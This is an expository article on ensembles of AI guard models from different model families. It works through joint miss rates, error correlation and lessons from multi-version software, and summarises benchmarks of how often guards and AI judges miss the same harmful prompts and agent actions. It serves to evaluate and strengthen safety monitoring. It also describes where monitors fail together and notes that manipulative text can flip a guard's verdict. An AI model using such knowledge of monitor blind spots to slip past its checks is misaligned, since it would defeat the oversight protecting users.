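# Ensembles of guard models built on different model families

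## Guard models and the case for mixing model families

A guard model is a classifier that screens the traffic of another AI system. It labels each prompt, response or proposed action safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software blocks what it labels unsafe. Most guards are language models. A developer starts from a base model, a general model pretrained on a large body of text, and either fine-tunes it on examples of harmful and harmless text or prompts it to act as a guard. Base models from one developer that share a lineage, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, form a model family. In a heterogeneous ensemble, the operator combines the verdicts of two or more guards from different families, called members, into one decision. Operators hope that some member will catch what the others miss.

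### What a guard takes in and returns

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, write the task as a function. Given a user's prompt X and the protected model's response S, a guard G returns three labels:

(ŷ_prompt, ŷ_response, ŷ_refusal) = G(X, S)

The labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. Many guards return less. According to Google's *ShieldGemma* model page, that guard takes a text and a set of policies and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates them. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card describes a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", with codes after an unsafe verdict showing which of fourteen categories the content violates. The guard in Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, adds a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the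 operator's policy. Strict mode treats this label as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes models with no built-in list of harms, which take the operator's own written policy along with each input and return a label and their reasoning.

A guard model that gives a one-word answer can usually also provide a confidence score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of "Yes" can serve as the score. The model card for Google's *shieldgemma-2b* recommends running the model this way. The operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

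A guard can check the requests sent to the protected model, the model's responses, or both. An input guard blocks a harmful request before the model answers. An output guard blocks only harmful answers, so the model can still respond safely to a harmful request. Meta reports that in some internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Most open guards classify finished responses, though Qwen Team also offers a variant that classifies each token as the model generates it. Guards can also screen the actions an agent proposes, such as calling tools or running code. One of Llama Guard 4's categories covers abuse of code interpreters, and the page for IBM's Granite Guardian on Ollama, a distributor of open models, lists a check on an agent's function calls.

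A guard can miss a harmful input by passing it as safe, or produce a false positive by flagging a harmless input as unsafe. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a guard flags, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. Developers like to quote the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it is a single figure. F1 is a poor guide for an ensemble because it blends misses with false positives, which behave differently when guards are combined.

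### Seven guards and their base models

Four more sources complete the list of guards below. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* gives the lineage of the current Granite Guardian, which replaces version 3.3. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists that guard's base model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents the small guard, which is an encoder. An encoder processes the whole text at once and scores each label directly, whereas the other six guards generate their answers as text.

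| Guard | Base model | What it returns | Source for the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B parameters) | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | safe/unsafe, category codes | Meta |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B, 27B) | Gemma 2 | Yes/No with a probability | Google |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Granite 4.1 8B | yes/no score | IBM Research |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Qwen3 | safe/controversial/unsafe, category, refusal | Qwen Team |
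| WildGuard (7B) | Mistral-7B | prompt harm, response harm, refusal | Harsh and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B, 120B) | gpt-oss | label under a supplied policy, with reasoning | OpenAI |
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | GLiNER2, an encoder | a probability for each label | Zaratiana and colleagues |

Product names are a bad guide to model family. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard is built on Llama 3.1 and GuardReasoner on Llama 3.1 or 3.2, so an operator who pairs either of them with Llama Guard is still using only one family. DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard are both built on Qwen3, and DuoGuard uses the older Qwen 2.5. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues includes eleven guards that are generative language models, but they come from only seven families.

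### How unequal single guards are

In a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Harsh and colleagues tested fourteen open guards on 79,331 English prompts, running each guard alone without combining verdicts. The prompts come from four public datasets: HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two small sets of requests that a model should refuse; BeaverTails, which human annotators labelled; and RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of naturally occurring text that Perspective API scored automatically for toxicity. After filtering, 43,393 prompts counted as unsafe and 35,938 as safe.

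Qwen3Guard's 4B version had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 4, three times its size, missed two thirds of them, and the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. Recall had little relation to model size (its correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.21, p = 0.48). The table gives recall in percent for eight of the fourteen models, with the number of unsafe prompts in each dataset.

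| Guard | Family | All (43,393) | HarmBench (103) | StrongREJECT (154) | BeaverTails (11,553) | RealToxicityPrompts (31,583) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen | 84 | 100 | 55 | 95 | 80 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Llama | 77 | 99 | 100 | 88 | 73 |
| WildGuard | Mistral | 74 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 67 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Granite | 69 | 99 | 100 | 86 | 62 |
| DynaGuard | Qwen | 67 | 98 | 100 | 85 | 59 |
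| ShieldGemma 2B | Gemma | 45 | 82 | 89 | 65 | 38 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama | 33 | 92 | 93 | 63 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | gpt-oss | 25 | 81 | 83 | 36 | 20 |

RealToxicityPrompts, in the last column, supplies 73% of the unsafe prompts and, calculating from the published recalls, about 85% of Llama Guard's misses. Its labels are also the least reliable of the four datasets. A prompt counts as unsafe if any of seven toxicity scores exceeds 0.5, and each score is an average over the prompt and its continuation. The benchmark tests guards on prompts only, so passing a mild prompt can count as a miss if the continuation was toxic.

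Policy is a larger problem. Llama Guard caught 12% of the prompts in the profanity category and ShieldGemma 14%, but profanity is not among Llama Guard's fourteen categories or the four that Google built ShieldGemma to detect. Harsh and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard relies on keywords, because it does well on explicit harms and badly on implicit ones. A mismatch between its policy and the benchmark's seems at least as good an explanation. Meta leaves competitors out of its own evaluation because their policies differ, and reports 69% recall with 11% false positives on English responses in an in-house test. The gap between the developer's result and the benchmark's is wider for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI measured an F1 of 82.9% on its 2022 moderation dataset under its own policies, against 38% in the benchmark.

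Qwen3Guard's top rank also depends on Harsh and colleagues' choice to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered the guard's recall to 46.75% and its rank to tenth. The published precision implies that, with "controversial" counted as unsafe, the guard flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. For the other thirteen guards, the paper's confusion matrices show more false positives than its precision figures imply, so only rough comparisons are possible. All the safe prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic such as coding questions.

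Qwen Team's own results show that the better setting depends on whose labels one adopts. On the prompts of Aegis, a safety dataset from Nvidia, the 8B guard scores an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, which consists of real user queries to a chatbot, loose mode does better, scoring 82.8 to strict mode's 68.9. The reported average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each dataset, which an operator with one stream of traffic can't do.

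Even after allowing for all this, the guards perform very unequally. On BeaverTails, which people labeled, recall in the table still ranges from 36% to 95%. But the ranking depends on this benchmark's policy and would probably change under another.

### Why different families might fail differently

If an operator blocks an input whenever at least one guard in the ensemble flags it, a harmful input gets through only when every guard misses it, which is called a joint miss. A second guard therefore helps only by catching harmful inputs that the first one misses. If it misses the same inputs, it adds only cost and false positives. How often two guards miss together depends on their separate miss rates and the correlation between their misses.

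Correlation is likely to be lower across families for three reasons. Developers pretrain on different text, so a slang term, drug name or minority language may be well covered in one base model's training data and barely covered in another's. Meta warns that the base model's training data may limit Llama Guard 4's common-sense judgement, multilingual ability and policy coverage. Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, also differ. Llama Guard 4 shares its tokenizer with Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, while a guard from another family may split a misspelt or disguised word at different points, so a disguise that works on one may fail on the other. Developers also fine-tune on their own safety data, using their own lists of harms.

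The benchmark's results by category are consistent with this. MD-Judge, a guard built on the Chinese base model InternLM2, caught 99% of the violent prompts but only 43% of the profane ones, while EthicalEye, a small encoder, caught 19% of the violent prompts and 92% of the profane ones. However, these rates are for single guards, and such rates generally aren't enough to determine how often two guards miss the same prompt.

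StrongREJECT is an exception, because some guards missed nothing there. Qwen3Guard passed about 70 of the 154 prompts and WildGuard passed none, so a pair of the two would have had no joint misses. It looks like a fine advertisement for mixing families until one notices that DynaGuard, built on the same Qwen3 as Qwen3Guard, also caught all 154. Whatever went wrong for Qwen3Guard on these prompts, a different base model was not needed to fix it. (The set is small, and the result is odd enough for a guard with perfect recall on HarmBench that a fault in the run is possible.)

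### Why they might fail together

Guards with different base models may have learned from the same examples. Rao and colleagues released WildGuardTrain, the 86,759 items used to train WildGuard. Liu and colleagues drew 68% of GuardReasoner's training data from it, and Zaratiana and colleagues also trained GLiGuard on it. An ensemble of the three would combine a Mistral model, a Llama model and a small encoder, but all three could be weak on any harm that WildGuardTrain covers poorly or mislabels. WildGuardTrain itself draws on older public collections, and some of the prompts it takes from them also went into Aegis.

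Guard models' training data can also overlap with the benchmarks used to test them. The BeaverTails data in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues had 27,186 items before filtering, exactly as many as the BeaverTails training split in GuardReasoner's data, so GuardReasoner was probably trained on those prompts.

Large models also write and label much of this material. Rao and colleagues generated benign prompts with GPT-4 and used GPT-4's labels to filter responses. In an audit of 500 items, those labels agreed with the human majority on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for GuardReasoner, and GPT-4.1 wrote the harm categories for GLiGuard. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes training mainly on synthetic data from a pipeline built around a language model. Guards from several families can inherit the same blind spot if one model labelled their training data. This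 is less of a concern for a pair such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, whose automatic labels came from different models. Qwen Team took its labels from a vote among Qwen models.

Some inputs are hard for people to classify as well as for guard models. Three people labelled each item of WildGuard's test set, and Rao and colleagues report an agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.55 on whether a prompt is harmful and 0.50 on whether a response is. They dropped items on which no two annotators agreed and settled the rest by majority. If two annotators labelled an item harmful and the third labelled it harmless, a guard that passes the item counts as having missed it. When several guards miss the same item, the cause may be the item itself, in which case no choice of base models will fix it.

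### Three kinds of diversity

"Diverse guards" can therefore mean three separate things, and the evidence for one doesn't carry over to another.

An ensemble has base-model diversity when its members come from different model families, with different pretraining and usually different tokenizers. Combining an encoder with a generative model also counts, since both are trained on data.

An ensemble is diverse in training data and policy when its members learned from different labelled examples or enforce different definitions of harm. Guards from the same model family can differ in these ways, as Qwen3Guard and DynaGuard do, while guards from different families can have largely the same data and policy, as WildGuard and GuardReasoner do. Differences in policy need particular care because two guards with different lists of harms will flag different inputs even if neither makes a mistake by its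 own rules. An operator who blocks on any flag will in effect enforce both lists.

Diversity of mechanism means pairing a language model with a different kind of check, such as a keyword list or a rule that limits an agent to approved commands. Such rules are often crude. Rao and colleagues tested a keyword detector for refusals that scored an F1 of 71.0%, compared with 74.3% for a small classifier trained for the task and 98.1% for GPT-4. But these rules fail for different reasons than language models do. Rephrasing a request defeats a keyword list, but text that manipulates a language model into changing its verdict has no effect on the list. Meta acknowledges that Llama Guard 4 may be vulnerable to such attacks. Many deployed stacks combine one guard model with fixed rules of this sort. Good performance from such a stack isn't evidence for mixing model families, because the stack contains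 only one.

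## How correlation between guards sets the joint miss rate

An ensemble that blocks an input when any guard flags it (the any-flag rule) misses only the harmful inputs that every guard misses, called joint misses. For two guards, the joint miss rate follows from their separate miss rates and the error correlation φ, which measures how strongly the guards tend to miss the same inputs. Most of the theory comes from software engineering in the 1980s, when researchers studied how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

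### The two-guard formula

Suppose both guards screen the same harmful inputs. Let M1 be 1 when the first guard misses an input and 0 when it catches it, and define M2 the same way for the second guard. The averages of M1 and M2 are the miss rates p1 and p2. The product M1·M2 is 1 only when both guards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

The covariance of M1 and M2 is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is the joint miss rate minus p1·p2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives φ. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so

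joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the guards miss independently. The second is the excess due to correlation, where the square root converts φ into a share of inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the same formula for stacks of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The formula is exact for any two guards that judge the same text. It doesn't apply directly if one layer rewrites the prompt before the next receives it, and it doesn't predict the success rate of an attacker who tailors prompts to the whole system.

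For two guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs, the square root is 0.09:

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of general-purpose models judging the actions of AI agents. At that level, the second guard still halves the misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated guard is useful as long as it catches anything the first one passes. But an operator who multiplied 10% by 10% would underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of nearly five.

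For a given correlation (φ), multiplying two guards' miss rates underestimates their joint miss rate by a larger factor as the guards improve. If each guard misses 1% and φ is 0.43, the joint miss rate is 0.44%, which is 44 times the 0.01% that multiplication gives.

### Unequal miss rates limit φ

Two guards can't jointly miss more inputs than the better one misses alone. If p1 is the lower miss rate, the joint miss rate is at most p1. Putting p1 on the left of the formula and solving for φ gives the largest possible value:

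φ_max = √( p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)) )

This equals 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For guards that miss 5% and 20%, it is 0.46.

The limit matters in practice because real guards can have very different miss rates. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 4B missed 16% of unsafe prompts and Llama Guard 4 missed 67%. On those prompts, φ between the two can't exceed 0.31, even if Llama Guard missed every prompt that Qwen3Guard missed. For this pair, even a seemingly mild correlation of 0.3 would mean that Llama Guard caught almost nothing that Qwen3Guard missed. Yang therefore reports φ divided by φ_max alongside φ.

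### Hard inputs are enough to make guards fail together

Two guards can have a positive φ without sharing a flaw from, for example, common training data. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that take a majority vote among versions of the same program written by separate teams. They showed that even versions developed with no contact between the teams tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

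Their central quantity is a difficulty function, θ(x). For programs, it is the proportion of all the programs that developers might write which would fail on input x. Applied to guards, it is the proportion of all the guards that developers might build which would miss prompt x. Draw two guards at random, each without regard to the other. Both miss prompt x with probability θ(x)², so on any one prompt they are independent. The joint miss rate over all prompts is the average of θ(x)², which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, split into two parts:

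joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first part is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every prompt is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% that independence predicts.

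The gap is much larger when difficulty varies as much as it plausibly does for harmful prompts. Suppose guards miss 90% of prompts only 2% of the time and the other 10% of prompts 82% of the time:

- Each guard's miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%.
- The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%.

If the guards' misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 1%. The two guards share no flaw in this example, but φ is 0.64 because a miss by the first guard is evidence that the prompt is hard. Given that miss, there is an 82% chance that the prompt is hard, and the second guard's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 68%. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) makes the same argument about a pair of emergency cooling pumps. If one pump has failed, conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too.

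φ therefore depends on the test prompts as well as the guards. If only 1% of the prompts were hard, the same two guards would have a φ of 0.23. If all were hard, φ would be zero, even though 67% of the prompts would get past both guards. A correlation measured on one benchmark is thus an unreliable estimate for another with a different share of hard prompts.

Small differences in difficulty can also matter when programs are very reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, no input causes more than 10% of the possible programs to fail, and the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut failures by more than five orders of magnitude, but under the model with varying difficulty, the reduction is about two orders of magnitude.

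These results are averages over all the pairs that developers might have built. A particular pair can do better or worse, and two guards might by luck have no misses in common.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experimental test. In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

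Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas their separate failure rates imply about 127 if failures were independent, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the shared faults. Some of these faults came from the same mistake in reasoning. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. The omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed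 every time the second did. For those failures alone, φ is only 0.40, the maximum possible with such unequal failure rates.

Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority vote, were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

The experiment covers one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Guards also differ from these programs because they learn from examples instead of following a specification, their labels are often disputable, and they miss far more than 1% of harmful inputs. The experiment therefore can't give a value of φ for guards. It does show that people working separately on the same task can make the same mistakes, and there is little reason to expect guard developers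 to be different.

### Making the methods deliberately different

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the versions come from the same pool, so one difficulty function applies to every version. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption. If a project manager makes two teams use different methods, inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. With difficulty functions θA and θB for the two methods, the result becomes

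joint miss rate = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Two deliberately different versions can therefore, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones would.

This is the best theoretical argument for mixing model families. Take the earlier example again, where a guard misses 82% of the prompts that are hard for it and 2% of the rest, but let the hard prompts differ between guards A and B. Each guard still misses 10% overall:

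| Hard for both | Hard for A only | Hard for B only | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |

An operator who mixes families hopes that the guards will miss different prompts. A different tokenizer or different pretraining data might well help one guard catch some prompts that another misses. But a prompt that is hard because its harm is subtle, or because human annotators disagree about it, would probably be hard for guards from any family.

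Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the case in the last row will arise in practice. In Knight and Leveson's data, the two universities' difficulty functions were positively correlated. Researchers did find a negative correlation in another experiment, where they had planted errors in the programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived. They do think it reasonable to expect different methods to beat a single method, provided the versions are equally reliable.

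A correlated guard can be a better partner than an uncorrelated one if it misses fewer harmful inputs on its own. Suppose a guard misses 10% of harmful inputs and the operator can pair it with either of two others. One also misses 10%, and its misses correlate with the first guard's at a φ of 0.43. The other misses 60%, and its misses are uncorrelated with the first guard's. Both guards miss 4.9% of harmful inputs in the correlated pair and 6% in the uncorrelated pair. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B both missed more than 60% of unsafe prompts in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, so on that traffic a more accurate guard from the first guard's family could be a better partner than either of them.

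### Multiplication-equivalent layers

It is hard to tell from φ how much protection a second guard has added. Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates, which for two guards is √(p1·p2). The result is the number of independent guards, each with miss rate g, that would have the same joint miss rate. Two guards that each miss 10% count as 2 layers if they are independent. With a φ of 0.43, they count as ln(0.0487)/ln(0.1), or about 1.3. In the example where 10% of prompts are hard for both guards, they count as about 1.2.

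If the guards' misses overlap completely, the joint miss rate is that of the best guard, so n can't be lower than

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal and rises as they diverge. Guards that miss 5% and 20% also have a g of 10%, but their floor is ln(0.05)/ln(0.1), again about 1.3. An n of 1.3 can therefore describe either a partly correlated pair with equal miss rates or an unequal pair in which the weaker guard adds nothing. Yang gives the floor with each result and, where the comparison matters, rescales n so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On that scale the equal pair scores about 0.3 and the unequal pair scores 0.

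A high n does not guarantee safety. For example, two independent guards that each miss half of all harmful inputs count as 2 layers, but together they still let a quarter of those inputs through.

### Three or more guards

With three guards, the miss rates and all the pairwise correlations are still not enough to determine the joint miss rate. Take three guards that each miss 10%, with a φ of 0.2 between every pair, so that each pair misses 2.8% together. Two quite different ensembles fit these figures:

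- All three pairs miss the same 2.8% of inputs. The three guards together then miss 2.8%, and the third guard has added nothing to the first two.
- Each pair misses a different 2.8%, and the third guard always catches what the other two miss. The three guards together then miss nothing.

Any value in between is also possible. Even if every pair of guards were independent, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, whereas multiplying the individual miss rates gives 0.1%. Eckhardt and Lee criticised an earlier model of redundant software for deriving joint failures from pairwise failures, and doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe them.

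The difficulty model can be used to estimate where in the range the joint miss rate will fall. If the same 10% of prompts are hard for every guard, two guards together miss 6.8%, three miss 5.5% and four miss 4.5%. Each extra guard mostly catches prompts that an earlier one has already caught. To measure the joint miss rate of a larger ensemble, an operator has to run every guard on the same harmful prompts and count those that all of them miss.

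### How many prompts a test needs

Joint misses are rare in a good ensemble, so counting them takes a large test set. With 300 harmful prompts, two guards that each miss 10% would produce about 3 joint misses if their misses were independent and about 8 if φ were 0.2, a difference small enough for chance to obscure.

Tests often find no joint misses, but this doesn't show that the true joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is P, the probability of seeing no joint miss in n independently drawn harmful prompts is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for P gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmful prompts without a joint miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For 99% confidence, Littlewood and colleagues give a figure of about 4,600 tests without a failure to support a rate of 0.1%.

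Benchmarks for guards are often smaller than this. For example, WildGuard caught all 154 StrongREJECT prompts, but the upper bound on the joint miss rate is still 1.9% for any ensemble that includes it. On one of Yang's three sets of agent actions, a layer of fixed rules had no joint misses with any of the general-purpose judges across 129 harmful actions. The upper bound there is 2.3%, and Yang gives only a lower limit for the number of layers.

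The bound also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the harmful traffic the ensemble will face, so fifty rewordings of one request count as closer to one test than to fifty.

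## How far misses overlap across model families

General-purpose models from different developers, when prompted to act as judges, miss many of the same harmful inputs, but not all. For dedicated guards such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, nobody seems to have published a joint miss rate for any pair. The measurements in this section come mostly from general-purpose models, tested on fixed sets of inputs that no attacker had adapted to them.

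### Rules and judges on the same agent actions

Yang's experiment comes closest to a test of a guard ensemble. It concerns AI agents, which call tools to do things like run a shell command or change a database. Yang collected 1,119 labeled proposed actions. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 deserve only a warning. Yang counts misses on the 560 that should be blocked.

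One of the checks is a layer of 174 fixed rules, each a text pattern that the action either matches or doesn't. The others are general-purpose chat models prompted as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge read the action, rated five kinds of risk and gave a verdict. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often names the threat. When Yang did show the descriptions to a fifth judge, a DeepSeek model, its misses on one set of 87 harmful actions fell from seven to none.

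Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both missed the same 5.2% (29 actions), compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% (7 actions) were missed by both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. These figures count an action as caught if a judge refers it to a human. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use Yang's strict scoring, which counts such an action as missed.

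The table groups the pairs by developer. The last column gives Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers, which equal 2 for a pair with independent misses. The correlations in the first two rows are calculated from Yang's counts.

| Pair | Harmful actions | φ | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges (3 pairs) | 560 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge (3 pairs) | 560 | 0.33 to 0.41 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
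| DeepSeek and another judge (4 pairs) | 431 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 1.26 to 1.34 |
| Rules and a Claude judge or GPT-5.5 (4 pairs) | 560 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

DeepSeek's judge provides the cleanest comparison across developers because Yang recorded which model version answered every call. Pairs that include it score about the same as pairs of Claude judges. DeepSeek judged only two of the three sets of actions, but the scores are still similar when the Claude pairs are limited to those two sets, where they score 1.24 to 1.33 on one and 1.36 to 1.48 on the other. Pairs with GPT-5.5 score a little higher, but Yang took its verdicts from an older run with no record of the version, date or full prompt, so the difference may come from how that run was done. Among pairs with recorded versions, Yang reports no advantage from pairing judges from different developers.

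Mixing models from different developers may still give a small advantage. The correlations are somewhat lower across developers than within Anthropic's models, but there are only three same-developer pairs to compare with. For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, the 95% interval on equivalent layers is 1.09 to 1.45, wider than any difference between the groups of judges.

Overlap varies more between individual pairs than between the groups. Under the strict scoring, Opus missed 61 actions, of which GPT-5.5 caught 34, Haiku 26 and Sonnet 8. Accuracy explains part of this difference, since Sonnet missed the most actions of the four judges and GPT-5.5 the fewest. Still, these counts would have been more useful than the developers' names to an operator choosing a partner for Opus.

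### What another member adds

Yang also measured what an extra check adds to three judges already in place. The four original judges form four possible trios. For each trio, Yang took the harmful actions that all three judges missed and counted how many the extra check caught:

| Judges already in place | Joint misses | Caught by the fourth judge | Caught by the 174 rules | Caught by a 50-pattern blocklist |
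|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and two Claude judges | 19 | 0 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 and two Claude judges | 22 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 and two Claude judges | 25 | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 13 | 28 | 2 |
| Total | 98 | 22 | 86 | 9 |

The totals count an action once for every trio that missed it, so the rules' total of 86 catches includes repeats. The comparison within each row is still fair, and the rules caught more than the fourth judge in every row. All four judges together missed 19 actions, and adding the rules cut that to 2. The size of the gap depends on the scoring. If a referral to a human counts as a catch, the totals are 31 for the rules and 21 for the fourth judge.

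A member's solo accuracy would not have predicted these results. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extended rules caught the same 86 as before. On the set that accounted for most of this improvement, all four judges had already caught every action the pack newly caught. The blocklist, by contrast, missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught a few that three judges had missed.

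The inputs that the existing members miss are a small part of any test set, so a new member's solo accuracy mostly reflects how it does on the rest. Solo accuracy is still relevant, though. The 174 rules and the blocklist work the same way, and the more accurate of the two added almost ten times as much as the other.

### Limits of the experiment

The rules, which Yang developed, had an advantage over the judges. They were tuned on the first of the three sets of actions, and although the project team wrote the second set later, the team added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. On those two sets, the rules missed about 6% of harmful actions.

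The third set covers cloud identity, databases and similar areas that the rules were not written for, and the rules missed 52.9% there. Pairing the rules with a judge beat pairing two judges in only one of twelve comparisons on that set. Yang also ran the checks on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. The rules missed 431 of them, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On these snippets, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence, though still less correlated than those of two judges.

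Joint misses were also few, between 7 and 14 for each pairing of the rules with a judge, so the correlations near zero are uncertain. Yang detected no correlation, but tried and failed to establish statistically that the rules and judges miss independently.

The judges are all large chat models given the same prompt template, and none is a dedicated guard. Yang lists other kinds of judge as untested. A small guard fine-tuned on labelled examples could miss quite different cases.

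The last problem, which affects anyone who relies on a model over a network, is that a different model may answer than the one requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the field that records which model served each call. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the third set but 32% of those in the first.

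Different versions of a model can behave very differently. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions when referrals counted as catches, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run but flagged 76 of the 379 harmless actions, up from 4. The correlations were steadier: with every version fixed, pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs that included the rules scored 1.88 to 2.18. An ensemble's overlap may therefore stay similar after an update, even if its measured miss rates no longer apply. Operators who run open guards on their own hardware can avoid such changes by keeping the same weights.

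### Nine judges from seven families

Yang's judges come from only three developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine general-purpose models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from their most common answer.

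The average φ correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Only two of the 36 pairs come from a single family, so the average almost entirely reflects overlap across families. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. On two similar datasets, the average φ was 0.35 and 0.33.

These tasks are unrelated to safety, and the judges were wrong on about a third of the items in the main dataset. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Even so, the average is very close to the median of 0.43 for Yang's judges of agent actions.

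Yang and Kohli both tried to estimate how much of the correlation comes from some inputs being harder than others, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other checks missed it, then compared actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks supplied the score and how referrals were counted. Yang warns against reading the remainder as evidence of a shared flaw.

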